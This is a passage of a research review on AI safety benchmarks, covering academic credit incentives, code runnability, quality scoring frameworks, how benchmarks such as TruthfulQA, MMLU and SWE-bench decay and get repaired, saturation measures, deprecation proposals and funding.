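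It is unclear how strongly this steers builders, because Baack and colleagues didn't interview them or track what they built next. Benchmarks are also unlikely to be widely adopted. Of those studied, 146 (63.2%) were highlighted by only one company, and 89 appeared for just one model. Academics share responsibility for the selection with company researchers, who made up 43.9% of the benchmarks' authors, while academics made up 39.0%. For benchmarks published in 2025, the figures were 49.3% and 33.0%.

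### Other reasons for narrow coverage

Several of the gaps would probably exist even if nobody cared about citations, partly because labelling that needs expert judgement is expensive. A company under pressure to release a model may prefer automatic scoring for the same reasons as a doctoral student. Eriksson and colleagues argue that commercial competition also shapes benchmarking, because it favours record scores over wider social concerns.

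The languages that dataset builders speak also affect which risks get measured. Offering more credit for a Hausa dataset, for example, would help only if it brought Hausa speakers into the work or paid for their time.

Privacy explains some of the shortage of realistic conversations. People tell chatbots about their illnesses, marriages and crimes, and removing names may not be enough to hide who they are. Yu and colleagues recommend sampling real conversations but acknowledge the privacy constraints. Most university teams, unlike companies, have no user logs to study, so they may rely on invented prompts even if they are willing to do the harder work of using real conversations.

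Some risks are also too dangerous to test realistically in public, so builders rely on proxies, which can mislead. WMDP, for example, uses 3,668 multiple-choice questions as a proxy for hazardous knowledge in biology, chemistry and cybersecurity. In Desai and colleagues' study, Claude Sonnet 4.5 refused to answer 666 of 1,000 WMDP questions, and the scoring rules counted each refusal as a wrong answer, so a model that withholds answers it knows could get the same score as one that doesn't know them.

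Each of these explanations predicts a different pattern of gaps across organisations. If labelling costs are the main obstacle, well-funded teams should cover more of the subjects that are expensive to label, whether they work at universities or companies. If privacy is the obstacle, companies should have realistic conversational tests that they don't publish. If hazardous content is the obstacle, government laboratories should have the same gaps in their public tests but fewer in their private ones.

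### Separating credit from the other causes

A first comparison would take fairly little work, because Yu and colleagues have released their coding of the 210 benchmarks, including whether each one grades severity. Someone could add the authors' employers and compare academic and company benchmarks that have the same risk, year and language and similar labelling costs. If the academic benchmarks still relied more on pass rates and single exchanges, academic credit would become a more plausible cause.

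This comparison has two weaknesses. First, the sample is small. If the 210 benchmarks were split evenly between academics and companies, and 17% of each group graded severity, chance alone could produce a gap of about 10 percentage points either way. Second, company researchers who publish benchmarks also want recognition, so both groups respond to some of the same rewards. A better comparison group would be tests that company or government staff built for internal use, without expecting to publish a paper. Their owners could disclose the subject, language, format and scoring method of each test without revealing the questions.

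The strongest test would compare academic benchmarks with internal tests before and after a change in academic rewards, such as a major conference starting to favour severity-graded benchmarks. Suppose the share with severity grades then rose from 15% to 30% among academic benchmarks and from 15% to 20% among internal tests. The estimated effect of the new reward would be the difference between the two rises, or 10 percentage points. This estimate would be sound only if nothing else affected the two groups differently at the same time. For instance, if a foundation had also begun paying universities for expert labelling that year, the money could account for some or all of the 10 points.

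## Whether users reward well-made benchmarks

Citations reward careful work only if users prefer well-made benchmarks. There is little evidence on whether they do, partly because researchers have mostly measured code quality, which is only one part of a benchmark's quality.

### Four kinds of quality

A hypothetical benchmark of 500 questions about household safety has correct labels if the replies it counts as safe are safe. It has construct validity if a high score means that a chatbot gives safe advice in general. Its code works if a stranger can download and run the test. Its documentation is clear if that stranger can find out how to install the test, where the questions came from and what the score means.

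A benchmark can be well made in some ways and not in others. The code might run perfectly while marking 60 safe replies as dangerous, or the labels might all be correct while every question is about bleach. Users notice broken code much more easily than wrong labels, because a broken script stops them within the first hour, while a wrong label only makes the score slightly wrong. They can therefore reward working code and clear documentation more easily than correct labels or construct validity.

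Benchmarks can also have less visible flaws. According to Stanford HAI's *Squashing 'Fantastic Bugs'* (2025), researchers who evaluated thousands of benchmarks concluded that 5% could have serious flaws. Construct validity is often weak too. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reports a review by 29 experts of 445 language-model benchmarks from leading conferences. Only 53.4% of the papers offered evidence of construct validity, even though an argument that the design reflected what users want was enough to count. Most papers (78.2%) defined what they meant to measure, but nearly half of those definitions were open to dispute, often including those in alignment benchmarks, which test properties such as "harmlessness".

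Only 16.0% of the papers used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare models. A score of 86% on 500 questions has a margin of error of about three percentage points, so a user who picks a chatbot that scored 88% over one that scored 86% may be relying on a difference due to chance.

### Running the code of 31 safety benchmarks

Chu, Shen and colleagues (2026) examined in *Benchmark of Benchmarks* whether the code of safety benchmarks works and whether benchmarks with better code are more widely adopted. They searched two academic databases for benchmarks of jailbreaks, prompt injection and hallucination (false statements that look correct). The search covered the period from ChatGPT's launch on 30 November 2022 to 1 November 2024, and 31 of the 39 papers it found met their criteria. Their control group was 382 other papers on the same topics from four curated GitHub lists. Those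 lists also included all 31 benchmark papers, so both groups consist of fairly visible research.

Two doctoral researchers, one junior and one senior, independently tried to run each benchmark's example scripts. They followed the authors' instructions, noted any repairs needed, and gave up if the code still didn't run after four hours. If their results differed, the study used the better one. The manual work took more than 220 hours.

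Scripts ran for 68% of the benchmarks, but only 39% ran without modification. The paper also says that 61% of benchmark repositories need modification before they can run. That figure is misleading, because it is simply everything outside the 39%, including benchmarks that never ran and benchmarks that had no code at all. The published percentages imply the following numbers:

| Result | Benchmarks | Share of 31 |
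|---|---|---|
| Ran without modification | 12 | 39% |
| Ran after repairs | 9 | 29% |
| Never ran | 3 | 10% |
| Had no public code to run | 7 | 23% |

Twelve of the 24 benchmarks with code ran as supplied, and nine needed repairs. The most common problems were mismatched software versions and scripts that pointed to nonexistent folders.

Repairs can make results harder to compare. Of the 27 public repositories, 21 used a software library from OpenAI whose commands changed in version 1.0, and six of these had not handled the change properly. One tester fixed these failures by rewriting the commands, while the other added code to keep the old commands working. Chu and colleagues don't report whether the two repairs led to different scores. If the scores did differ, two papers could report results on the same benchmark without readers knowing that the tests were different.

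Documentation was often poor as well. Only five benchmarks (16%) had a flawless installation guide. Another four had guides that worked but left out software versions, and 14 had guides with problems. Since 12 benchmarks ran without modification and only nine had a fully working guide, at least three had working code but faulty documentation. Two repositories included ethical guidance, even though some openly contained harmful text produced by models. Most of the papers discussed ethics, but people can download the files without reading the paper.

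The study's definition of "runnable" was also generous. The testers took about two hours on average to get a script running, including setup and repairs. Of the 42 safety researchers Chu and colleagues surveyed, 32 said they normally spend less than two hours checking whether a repository is usable. Many users might therefore abandon a benchmark that the testers managed to run.

Quality mostly did not improve over the two years. Only the availability of installation guides improved significantly, because one of the two benchmarks from early 2023 lacked one. The other tests had little chance of detecting a trend, because they compared groups of only 2, 9, 16 and 3 benchmarks. Older code had also had more time to break before anyone tested it, so the results reflect both its quality at release and how well it had lasted.

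### Maintenance compared with other safety papers

Benchmark authors shared and maintained their code more than control-paper authors did. Of the benchmark papers, 87% had a public repository, compared with 44% of the controls. Benchmark code averaged 5.9 out of 10 on Pylint, a program that checks Python code for errors and poor style, while control code averaged 5.2. A randomly chosen benchmark repository would have more commits (saved changes to the files) than a randomly chosen control repository about 69% of the time.

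Benchmark authors also answered users' questions faster, but when the researchers repeated the analysis 31 times, leaving out a different benchmark each time, the difference was significant in only 16 runs. They found no significant difference in code complexity, the number of errors detected or the time since the last commit.

Authors may take more care of code that other people need to run. But a high number of commits doesn't prove long-term maintenance, because authors may make most of them before release or in the first few weeks. The time since the last commit better indicates whether they still maintain the code, and benchmarks did no better than the controls on that measure.

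Chu and colleagues blame the poor code partly on how academic credit is given. They argue that peer review and citation counts ignore code quality, while the early-career researchers who use the code have to spend time debugging it. This is plausible, but if academic credit were the main cause, benchmarks with company co-authors might be expected to have better code, and Chu and colleagues found no difference in their Pylint scores. That result is weak evidence because the sample is small and company researchers may want recognition too.

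### Citations, stars and prominent authors

Chu and colleagues measured adoption mainly by citation density, the average number of citations a paper receives per day after its release, excluding self-citations. Using a daily average makes older and newer papers easier to compare. They also counted GitHub stars, which users give to repositories they like or want to find again.

Benchmark papers were not cited significantly more or less than the controls. They averaged 30.6 citations and the controls 47.8, but the researchers tested the difference by comparing ranks, because a few highly cited papers can greatly raise an average. By the same method, benchmarks had significantly more GitHub stars. A randomly chosen benchmark repository would have more stars than a randomly chosen control about 67% of the time.

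These results suggest that a typical author doesn't lose citations by building a safety benchmark instead of writing another kind of safety paper. By contrast, data papers at the software conference MSR had half as many citations as other papers there. However, the higher average among the controls may mean that other kinds of safety research offer a better chance of a very highly cited paper.

Author prominence predicted citations much better than code quality did. Chu and colleagues measured prominence by the highest h-index among a paper's authors. (A researcher has an h-index of 40 if 40 of their papers have at least 40 citations each.) This measure had a rank correlation of 0.71 with citation density. With only 31 papers, the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.45 to 0.85, but even the low end is substantial. The h-index did not correlate significantly with any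 measure of code quality.

The Matthew effect could explain this pattern, but so could real differences between the benchmarks. Prominent researchers may choose more useful topics, write better questions or have larger teams. The benchmark's own success can't explain much of the correlation, because one paper can raise an author's h-index by at most one. To separate the effects of fame and quality, researchers would need an independent measure of benchmark quality, which Chu and colleagues acknowledge they don't have.

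They found no significant relationship between citation density and company involvement, continent or publication status. A benchmark can become popular without formal publication. AdvBench, for example, is still a preprint but has more than 2,600 citations, according to Solanke. Solanke also argues that users often choose benchmarks by reputation and headline numbers, which would favour well-known authors, but doesn't test this.

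### Whether working code earns citations

Papers with runnable code had a significantly higher citation density than papers with no accessible code. Chu and colleagues conclude that researchers reward code that works, however untidy it is. But testing that conclusion requires comparing working code with broken code, and only three benchmarks had code that never ran. The study found no significant difference between those three and the 21 whose code did run.

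Benchmarks whose code ran unmodified were cited significantly more than papers without accessible code, while benchmarks whose code needed repairs were not. But the two groups of benchmarks did not differ significantly in citations. Releasing usable code may therefore gain an author citations, but there is no good evidence that fixing its remaining bugs gains any more.

Earlier research on machine learning in general found a similar pattern. *Does the Market of Citations Reward Reproducible Work?* (Raff, 2022) found that papers were cited more if another team had reproduced their results, and also if the authors had shared their code. Raff had chosen many of the papers out of personal interest, so the sample may not be typical. The same method showed no relationship between reproducibility and citations in psychology, economics and social science.

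Popularity could also improve the code, because a benchmark with many users gets more bug reports, and its authors have more reason to respond. A survey of code at a single point in time can't distinguish this effect from users favoring well-made benchmarks. Comparing a benchmark's citations before and after a major repair would be more informative, especially with similar unrepaired benchmarks as controls.

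In Chu and colleagues' study, no measure of code quality or maintenance correlated significantly with adoption, but the sample was too small to rule out a moderate correlation. With 27 repositories, a correlation must exceed about 0.38 to be significant, and their correction for running many tests raises that threshold. They showed that their comparisons with the control papers could detect medium-sized differences, but did no such check for these correlations. In one exploratory analysis, benchmarks with more coding errors had more citations. The researchers don't rely on this result, which came from fitting eight factors to only 31 papers.

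Even a much larger study of code style would not show whether users care about quality in general, because Pylint doesn't check whether a benchmark marks replies correctly. A program could get full marks from Pylint and still use 60 wrong labels. Users who ignore coding style may be making a sensible choice, since an untidy program could score every reply correctly. In the survey, 20 of the 42 researchers said that better code made them more willing to cite a paper, and 14 said it made no difference.

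Safety benchmarks with more frequent updates or faster replies to users did not have significantly more citations. This is some of the most direct evidence that maintaining a safety benchmark earns little academic credit, but it comes from the same small sample, and the number of updates doesn't measure whether they fixed anything important.

### Other signs of what users value

Citations are an imperfect measure of use. *Interactive Evaluation Requires a Design Science* (2026) points out that they also depend on a paper's venue and age, the size of its research community and current trends. Star counts are hard to compare because some authors create a repository long after releasing their benchmark. In Chu and colleagues' data, the correlation between citation density and the equivalent measure for stars was only 0.47, so a benchmark's popularity can look rather different depending on which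 is used. The data end in November 2024 and cover three topics, leaving out bias and most tests of agents.

Downloads are closer to actual use, and they appear to be linked to documentation. *Navigating Dataset Documentations in AI* (2024) analysed 7,433 dataset descriptions on Hugging Face. It found that 86.0% of the 100 most downloaded datasets had every recommended section filled in, compared with 7.9% of those with no downloads. The gap is too large to be chance, but its cause is unclear. Good documentation may attract users, or authors may document more once people start using their data. Many datasets with no downloads may also be experiments that their owners never expected anyone else to use.

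The evidence from companies is less encouraging about whether users reward correct labels. Baack and colleagues found that criticism of a benchmark's quality seemed to have little effect on how often model announcements mentioned it. For example, more than 60% of mentions of Humanity's Last Exam, a test of expert knowledge, came after reviewers had published evidence of errors in its answers. But the test was new in 2025 and still gaining users, so mentions might have risen even faster without the review. Companies may also have kept using it because their competitors did.

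Nobody seems to have tested directly whether users reward construct validity. Bean and colleagues' review would be a good starting point, because it records which of the 445 papers offered evidence of validity. Someone could compare the citations of those papers with the rest, matching them by year, topic and author prominence. A difference would still be hard to interpret, because when two experts reviewed the same paper, they agreed only moderately.

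### BetterBench and its scores

*BetterBench* (Reuel, Hardy and colleagues, 2024) is a broader assessment of quality that covers 24 benchmarks, including several safety tests. The team drew up 46 criteria from published research and interviews with more than 20 policymakers, developers, users and researchers, and grouped them by stages in a benchmark's life. At least two team members scored each benchmark, giving 15 points for fully meeting a criterion, 10 for partly meeting it, 5 for only mentioning the issue and 0 otherwise. They considered an average of 10 reasonably good.

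| Stage | Criteria | Example | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Design | 14 | Experts in the subject took part | 10.7 |
| Implementation | 11 | A script replicates the published results | 6.1 |
| Documentation | 18 | The authors specify a licence | 10.1 |
| Maintenance | 3 | Someone checked the code within the past year | 9.7 |

The researchers set no criteria for retirement, the final stage, because they couldn't judge how authors would retire benchmarks still in use. Implementation was clearly the weakest stage. Few of the benchmarks came with a script that replicated all their original results, and for 14 of the 24, their authors neither ran the same model several times nor reported any statistical uncertainty.

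Benchmarks with better designs tended to be easier to use, with a correlation of 0.655 between the two scores. But a benchmark could be strong in one area and weak in another. The widely used TruthfulQA ranked at the top for documentation and near the bottom for maintenance. Developers evidently kept using it without active maintenance, although it's impossible to tell from one case whether the good documentation helped.

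BetterBench can't show whether users prefer better benchmarks in general, because Reuel and colleagues chose widely used ones and so had no unpopular benchmarks for comparison. They did find that popularity doesn't guarantee quality. MMLU had the lowest overall score (5.5) and GPQA scored 11.0, yet developers reported results on both without mentioning the difference. By 2025, GPQA's Diamond subset ranked second in Baack and colleagues' list of popular benchmarks and MMLU ranked tenth. Quality may explain the gap, but GPQA is also newer and harder, which makes it more useful for comparing recent models.

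The scores have other limits. Every criterion within a stage has equal weight, so listing a contact person counts as much towards the maintenance score as checking that the code still works. Reuel and colleagues also did not assess construct validity, which they say would take experts in each subject. A benchmark could therefore score well by describing its purpose clearly and still fail to measure what it describes.

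BetterBench promised regular updates. It calls its online list of scores a "living database" and invites suggestions for new benchmarks. As of September 2026, however, its home page still described the original 24 benchmarks and 46 criteria.

### When quality scores disagree

A later project that shares an author with BetterBench reached quite different scores. McGregor, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Risk Management for Mitigating Benchmark Failure Modes*, listed 57 ways in which a benchmark could mislead someone making a real decision, such as whether a chatbot is safe to deploy. They also listed 196 precautions and gave 26 benchmarks credit for the ones their builders had taken. They calculated each risk as

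risk = severity × likelihood

where likelihood starts at 1 and falls with each precaution that makes the problem less likely. For example, developers may learn to beat a test if they can run it as often as they like. The researchers gave this problem a severity of 0.8, so the initial risk is 0.8 × 1 = 0.8. Restricting access reduces the likelihood to 0.3 and the risk to 0.24, which earns the benchmark about 0.56 points.

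McGregor and colleagues found no significant relationship between their scores and BetterBench's. GPQA scored twice as high as MMLU on BetterBench, but the two averaged 43 and 40 out of 100 in McGregor and colleagues' scoring. Some of the difference between the two sets of scores may be noise, because the severity and likelihood figures are expert estimates. When five of the researchers separately scored the bias test BBQ, all five agreed on only 117 of the 196 precautions.

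The two systems also differ on test data. BetterBench gives points for making it accessible, while McGregor and colleagues give points for keeping parts of it private. If experts disagree this much, users who don't adopt the benchmarks that one system rates highly may still care about quality but need a different kind.

Most of the 26 benchmarks scored very poorly for longevity, meaning how well their results remain meaningful over time. BBQ and TruthfulQA both scored 0. McGregor and colleagues attribute the low scores mainly to the pressure on academics to publish their data. The highest longevity score, 75, went to AILuminate, a safety benchmark intended partly to help companies decide which systems to deploy. Its builders keep the program that judges the replies private, because a developer who had it could filter out every reply it would mark as unsafe. A safety test that every developer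 can pass at will is of no use to those companies. One of the researchers behind the scoring system also worked on AILuminate, so its high score is not fully independent evidence.

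## How benchmarks decay after publication

An unchanged benchmark can become less useful as the models, software and facts around it change. Its original authors can repair it, other researchers can publish a corrected version as a new paper, and companies that need a working test can pay for the repair. Among safety benchmarks, TruthfulQA has the clearest history of decay and repair. MMLU and SWE-bench test ability rather than safety, but their decay and repair are better documented.

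### Causes of decay

| Problem | Who tends to notice | Who could fix it | What the fixer gains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong labels | Users who read individual items | The authors or outside experts | Outsiders can publish an audit, while authors gain little |
| Changed software or services | Users whose scripts fail | The authors, or whoever maintains a shared copy | A working test, but almost no credit |
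| Leaked items | Developers who can search their training data | Authors, by writing new items, or developers, by filtering their data | Authors may get a new paper, while developers may get lower scores |
| Saturated scores | Anyone who compares the top models | Anyone able to write harder items | A new benchmark paper |
| An obsolete task | Experts in the subject and people who deploy AI systems | The authors, by limiting their claims or withdrawing the test | Nothing, and perhaps fewer citations |

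When a benchmark depends on an outside service that closes, its users can't restore the service the way they can often repair a broken script. Google's Perspective API, which scores text for toxicity, will shut down on 31 December 2026, and its operators state in their *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period* that they won't offer direct help with migration. *Bye Bye Perspective API* (Hartmann, Tonneau et al., 2026) calls the service the de facto standard for automated toxicity measurement in language-model research. RealToxicityPrompts, one of the safety datasets developers used most in 2024, was built around Perspective's scores. Researchers can switch to another scoring program, but the new results may not be comparable with the published ones.

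Repairs to a dataset may also fail to reach copies of it. HaluEval tests whether a model can tell accurate answers from hallucinated ones. In its question-answering part, accurate answers average 2.3 words and hallucinated ones 11.2, so a program can do very well just by measuring length. *Judging by the Cover* (Namjoo, Ogasawara and colleagues, 2026) found that a later benchmark, HaluBench, took 10,000 of its 14,900 test items from HaluEval and inherited the shortcut. If the answers in HaluEval were rewritten, someone would still have to update HaluBench.

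An obsolete task is easy to miss because the code still runs and the labels are still correct. *Deprecating Benchmarks* (San Joaquin, Gipiškis and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of the Needle-in-a-Haystack test, in which a model has to find one fact in a long text. Many practical systems have to find several facts and reason about them, so a perfect score is weak evidence that a model can do that work.

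### TruthfulQA and its revisions

TruthfulQA, released in 2021, has 817 questions about common misconceptions. Its original multiple-choice format, MC1, offers one true answer and several false ones. Many of the false answers paraphrase one another because the authors wrote them to help mark free-form replies, so a model that sees all the options can often find the true answer by picking the odd one out.

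While working on a Google DeepMind project, Alex Turner noticed that many of TruthfulQA's answers could be guessed without seeing the questions. Turner calculated that a simple decision tree could in theory score 79.6% this way, and built a working version that scored 66.6%. *Truth Neurons* (2025) avoided the original format because of the 79.6% figure. After Turner showed a draft to TruthfulQA's authors, they released a version with one true and one false answer per question and recommended using it instead. According to *DISCO* (2025), the revision also fixed typos and removed outdated questions.

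The authors announced the repair in a forum post, so it earned them little formal credit. They also ran models on both versions and found closely related scores, which suggested that earlier results were probably still valid.

The revised version also had shortcuts. In *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation*, Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025) trained a small language model on answer pairs without the questions, and it picked the true answer in 83% of unseen pairs. Some of this accuracy may reflect real knowledge, because a model can recognise many false statements without seeing the question.

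Namjoo and colleagues avoided that problem by using a classifier without factual knowledge of the world. It uses only six features of an answer's wording, including its length and the number of negations, and it classified 68.9% of the answers correctly, compared with 50% for guessing. Negations provided most of the signal, partly because the true answer to a question about a misconception often starts with "No".

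The outside team then removed the 314 of 790 pairs that contributed most to these patterns and released the rest as TruthfulQA-476. The classifier does barely better than chance on this version, but with fewer pairs, the margin of error for a model that scores 80% would rise from about 2.8 to 3.6 percentage points. The team got a paper and a named dataset from the work, and users now have three versions to choose from.

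Only some users have switched to the authors' revision. *DISCO* and *Truth Neurons* adopted it within months, but *TuneAhead* (2026) still treated MC2 as the official setting, and in October 2026 *TRACESTEER* described MC1 and MC2 as standard. Testing software helps keep the old formats in use. The *TruthfulQA* page of Inspect Evals, the UK AI Security Institute's library of tests, listed only MC1 and MC2 as options after its February 2026 update. EvalScope, another testing toolkit, uses MC1 by default. These examples don't show what share of users switched, but changing the default in a popular toolkit would probably reach more people than another announcement.

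Using the old format is sometimes acceptable. *TRACESTEER* separately calculates the probability the model assigns to each answer, so the model can't compare the options and pick the odd one out. Inspect Evals shows all the options together, so the model can still use that shortcut.

The free-form version of TruthfulQA avoids multiple-choice shortcuts but has decayed in other ways. It originally used two specially trained versions of GPT-3 to mark replies, and *DISCO* had to replace them because OpenAI had withdrawn the underlying models. *TRACESTEER* used a Qwen model as its judge, so "TruthfulQA scores" in two papers can come from different judges. *HalluLens* (2025) notes that some of the reference answers are wrong or outdated. The answer to a question about when the most recent pandemic occurred will also eventually need changing.

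### MMLU and repair by new papers

MMLU is a multiple-choice test of knowledge in 57 subjects, from law to virology. For *Are We Done with MMLU?* (2024), Gema, Leang and colleagues had 14 experts check 100 randomly chosen questions from each subject, 5,700 in all. The experts recorded whether each question or its options were unclear, whether it had no correct option or more than one, and whether the official answer was wrong. They consulted a question's original source when they could find it.

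In virology, 57 of the 100 sampled questions had errors, most often a wrong official answer. Across all subjects, more than 9% of the sampled questions had errors. The estimate for the whole benchmark is 6.49%, presumably lower because the sample took the same number of questions from each subject, though subjects differ in size.

Gema and colleagues argue that the errors change how models rank, but their most striking example is exaggerated. They report that Llama 3.1 405B rose from 16th to first in virology when the faulty questions were excluded. However, the original ranks come from a leaderboard of at least 56 models, while the new ranks cover only ten. Among those ten, Llama rose from eighth to joint first. It had originally trailed the leaders by only three percentage points, and just 43 questions remained after the exclusions, so chance could explain much of the change.

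The team published its checked questions as a new dataset, MMLU-Redux. This earned academic credit for finding the errors but did not correct MMLU itself. Some developers adopted the checked set. DeepSeek, for example, reported its V3 model's scores on both MMLU-Redux and the original in 2024. Other papers kept using only the original, including *From Error Prediction to Causal Influence* (2026), which appeared more than two years after the audit.

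*Reset Is Not Recovery* (2026) used MMLU-Pro, a successor to MMLU that is harder for ordinary test-takers but whose right answers are easier to spot from the options alone. MMLU-Pro has up to ten options per question instead of four, and GPT-4 Turbo wrote many of the additional wrong ones. In Chandak and colleagues' experiment, a classifier that never saw the questions scored 41% on MMLU-Pro, where guessing would get 10%, and 39% on MMLU, where guessing would get 25%.

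A harder benchmark is probably easier to publish than a corrected answer key, because reviewers can see at once what is new about it. If so, researchers get more academic credit for replacing a benchmark than for repairing it, even when the replacement has faults that the original didn't.

### SWE-bench and repair by a company

SWE-bench, released in 2023, tests whether a model can fix bugs described in real reports from 12 open-source Python projects. Hidden tests check each fix. According to OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), some of these tests rejected correct fixes and so understated models' abilities. OpenAI needed accurate results partly because it tracks models' software engineering ability under its Preparedness Framework, its policy for managing severe risks.

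In 2024 OpenAI had software engineers review 1,699 SWE-bench problems, with three engineers independently checking each one. According to figures that San Joaquin and colleagues quote from the announcement, reviewers flagged 38.3% of the problems for unclear descriptions and 61.1% for tests that might reject valid solutions. OpenAI released 500 of the problems as SWE-bench Verified. The company organised the review and evidently paid for it, but gives no cost. The original team was also involved, since Carlos Jimenez, the lead author of SWE-bench, co-authored the announcement.

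SWE-bench Verified became a standard test for new models. By February 2026, progress had slowed, with the best score rising from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months, and OpenAI investigated whether the models or the benchmark caused the remaining failures. It had at least six engineers examine each of the 138 problems that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. They found serious flaws in about 82 of the problems (59.4%).

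The 82 flawed problems make up 16% of the benchmark, even though three experts had approved each one. A model that solved every sound problem and none of the flawed ones would score about 84%, so the best models were already close to the limit.

Some models could exceed that limit by remembering the answers. OpenAI found that GPT-5.2 had solved 31 problems that the company considered almost impossible. It then had another model question GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash about the benchmark. All three could reproduce the original fix or exact details of the description for some problems.

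OpenAI stopped reporting SWE-bench Verified scores and recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-bench Pro. In *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, it later estimated that about 30% of SWE-bench Pro's tasks were also broken. Hyrax's *SWE-Bench Pro Is Broken. So Is Your Procurement Logic* (2026), a software vendor's blog post, dates this audit to 8 July and reports that OpenAI withdrew its recommendation less than five months after making it.

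OpenAI competes on these benchmarks, so it has an interest in which ones people trust. Its published examples make the criticism easier to check and include evidence against its own model. The larger limitation is that a company pays for such work only on tests it needs. TruthfulQA and MMLU also had many users, but their public repairs depended mainly on researchers who chose to do the work.

### The 2026 saturation study

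*When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) examined 60 text benchmarks to find out how many could still separate the best models. It calls a benchmark saturated if the top models' scores are statistically indistinguishable and close to the highest level the benchmark seems to allow. If the scores are indistinguishable but well below that ceiling, the benchmark has stagnated, and a new kind of model might cause scores to diverge again.

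Their index compares the gap between the best score, s₁, and the fifth-best, s₅, with the expected error in that gap:

error = √[(s₁(1 − s₁) + s₅(1 − s₅)) / √n]

R = (s₁ − s₅) / error

saturation index = e^(−R²)

Here n is the number of test items. The index is 1 if the two scores are equal and approaches 0 as the gap grows. Of the 60 benchmarks, 29 had an index of at least 0.7, which the researchers call high or very high saturation, and 14 of those had an index of at least 0.9.

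The figure of 29 depends heavily on one choice in the formula. The usual statistical error divides by n, but Akhtar and colleagues divide by √n so that a few enormous benchmarks don't dominate the results. For a 500-item benchmark on which the best and fifth-best models score 90% and 86%, the index is 0.84, which counts as high. Dividing by n instead would make it 0.02, which counts as low. When the researchers made this change for all 60 benchmarks, the order stayed similar (a rank correlation of 0.92), but only 18.3% of the benchmarks stayed in the same category out of five. The study is therefore better evidence of how benchmarks rank by saturation than of how many are saturated.

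The index also covers only half of the definition, because it doesn't measure whether scores are near a ceiling. If five models all scored 30% on a very hard test, the index would be 1. Some of the 29 benchmarks may therefore have stagnated rather than saturated.

Older benchmarks tended to score higher on the saturation index, though the trend was not statistically significant. Saturation was high or very high in 42.9% of benchmarks released in the past two years and 54.5% of those more than five years old. Larger tests were less saturated, but this is partly a result of the index's formula, since more items mean a smaller expected error. Benchmarks curated by experts were less saturated than others of similar age.

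The researchers also conclude that keeping test items private doesn't prevent saturation. Only four of the 60 benchmarks were private, which is too few to support that conclusion. Even if it's correct, private items could still help prevent contamination.

Most of the benchmarks test general abilities, but a safety test can remain useful after it saturates. If every model refuses all of a benchmark's requests for bomb-making instructions, the test no longer ranks them, but a developer could use it to check that an update hasn't made a model worse. The danger is treating the perfect score as proof that the problem is solved. In slides about the study, Akhtar and Reuel (2026) warn that fixed lists of benchmarks in regulation may be especially vulnerable, because officials often can't update them as fast as the benchmarks go stale.

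Many benchmarks never attract enough use to saturate. *Mapping global dynamics of benchmark creation and saturation in artificial intelligence* (Ott, Barbosa-Silva and colleagues, 2022) covered 3,765 language and computer vision benchmarks on Papers With Code, a website that collected published results. Only 51% had results from three or more points in time. The website missed some results, so the true share was probably higher. But a study of a fixed set of popular benchmarks, like Akhtar and colleagues', will still understate how often people stop using a test.

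### A procedure for deprecation

San Joaquin and colleagues propose a formal way to withdraw benchmarks that no longer work. They list seven grounds for doing so:

- saturation
- contamination
- unbalanced data that a model can exploit
- a high rate of labelling errors
- an obsolete task
- assumptions that no longer hold
- changes in what words or labels mean

The list deliberately sets no thresholds, so it would not settle whether MMLU's estimated 6.49% error rate is high enough. Precedents are expected to develop over time, as in case law.

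Deprecation starts with an assessment of what is wrong and whether part of the benchmark is still usable. Leaked items or a few wrong labels may call for partial deprecation, in which the maintainers remove or correct the affected items. An obsolete task usually calls for full deprecation. Whoever makes the decision then publishes a report with the evidence, the affected version, a timetable, any replacement and advice on how to interpret past results. A notice should also appear wherever the benchmark was originally published, like a journal's retraction notice, and important users should be told directly.

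Outsiders could start the deprecation process if a benchmark's authors have left or refuse to act. In one of the proposal's hypothetical scenarios, a university group runs out of money to maintain a test of whether models can help synthesise controlled chemicals. A government safety institute asks the group to deprecate the test, waits for a fixed period, and then adds it to the institute's own public list of deprecated tests. In another scenario, the institute acts first because the matter is urgent, and the group appeals and produces an improved version. Appeals would need a contact person, a deadline and a board of independent experts, and authors could ask for partial instead of full deprecation.

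Withdrawing a benchmark breaks the record of progress, so a regulator who has compared models on the same test for three years would lose that comparison. San Joaquin and colleagues point out that developers can run a new test on existing models without retraining them, which makes replacing a benchmark cheaper than replacing training data. But this works only for models that are still available, and companies regularly retire old ones. A better safeguard is to run both versions on the same models before dropping the old one, as TruthfulQA did. If the two sets of scores agree closely, the older results are still somewhat useful. If they don't, the old comparisons were probably less reliable than they looked.

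Authors may also resist deprecation because it could damage their reputation or reduce their citations, and developers may want to keep a test on which their models do well. TruthfulQA's quick revision shows that authors don't always resist, though Turner had approached them privately and the flaw affected only one format. Full deprecation would be a much bigger concession. Giving the decision to outsiders reduces this conflict but creates others, since a company with an embarrassing score could lobby to have the test withdrawn. The independent board and the published evidence would make that harder.

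Deprecation lists would need maintenance too. San Joaquin and colleagues illustrate their proposal with a partly fictional report that withdraws parts of the original SWE-bench, effective November 2025, and directs users to SWE-bench Verified. Three months after that date, OpenAI was advising people to stop using SWE-bench Verified too.

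## Who pays to build and maintain evaluations

Funders could pay directly for benchmark work that earns little academic credit, but the effect depends on whether they pay for a finished benchmark, a single question or a maintainer's time.

### Prizes for finished benchmarks

The Center for AI Safety, a non-profit research organisation, ran SafeBench, a competition for new benchmarks that assess or reduce risks from AI. Schmidt Sciences, a philanthropic organisation, sponsored it. Eight of nearly 100 entries shared $250,000, according to the center's newsletter issue *An Open Letter Attempts to Block OpenAI Restructuring*. Three won $50,000 each and five won $20,000 each.

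The judges considered how clearly a benchmark assessed safety, how much good would come from progress on it, and how easy its measurements were to evaluate. None of these criteria covers upkeep, and the announcement mentions no requirement or funding to maintain the winning benchmarks.

A prize is also paid after the work is finished, so a team that needed a salary to build a benchmark could not have relied on SafeBench for it. Spread over 100 entries, the prize fund comes to $2,500 each, which would not pay for several months of skilled labour. Teams could enter a paper they had already written, provided the benchmark came out after the competition opened in March 2024, so some of the money probably rewarded work that would have happened anyway.

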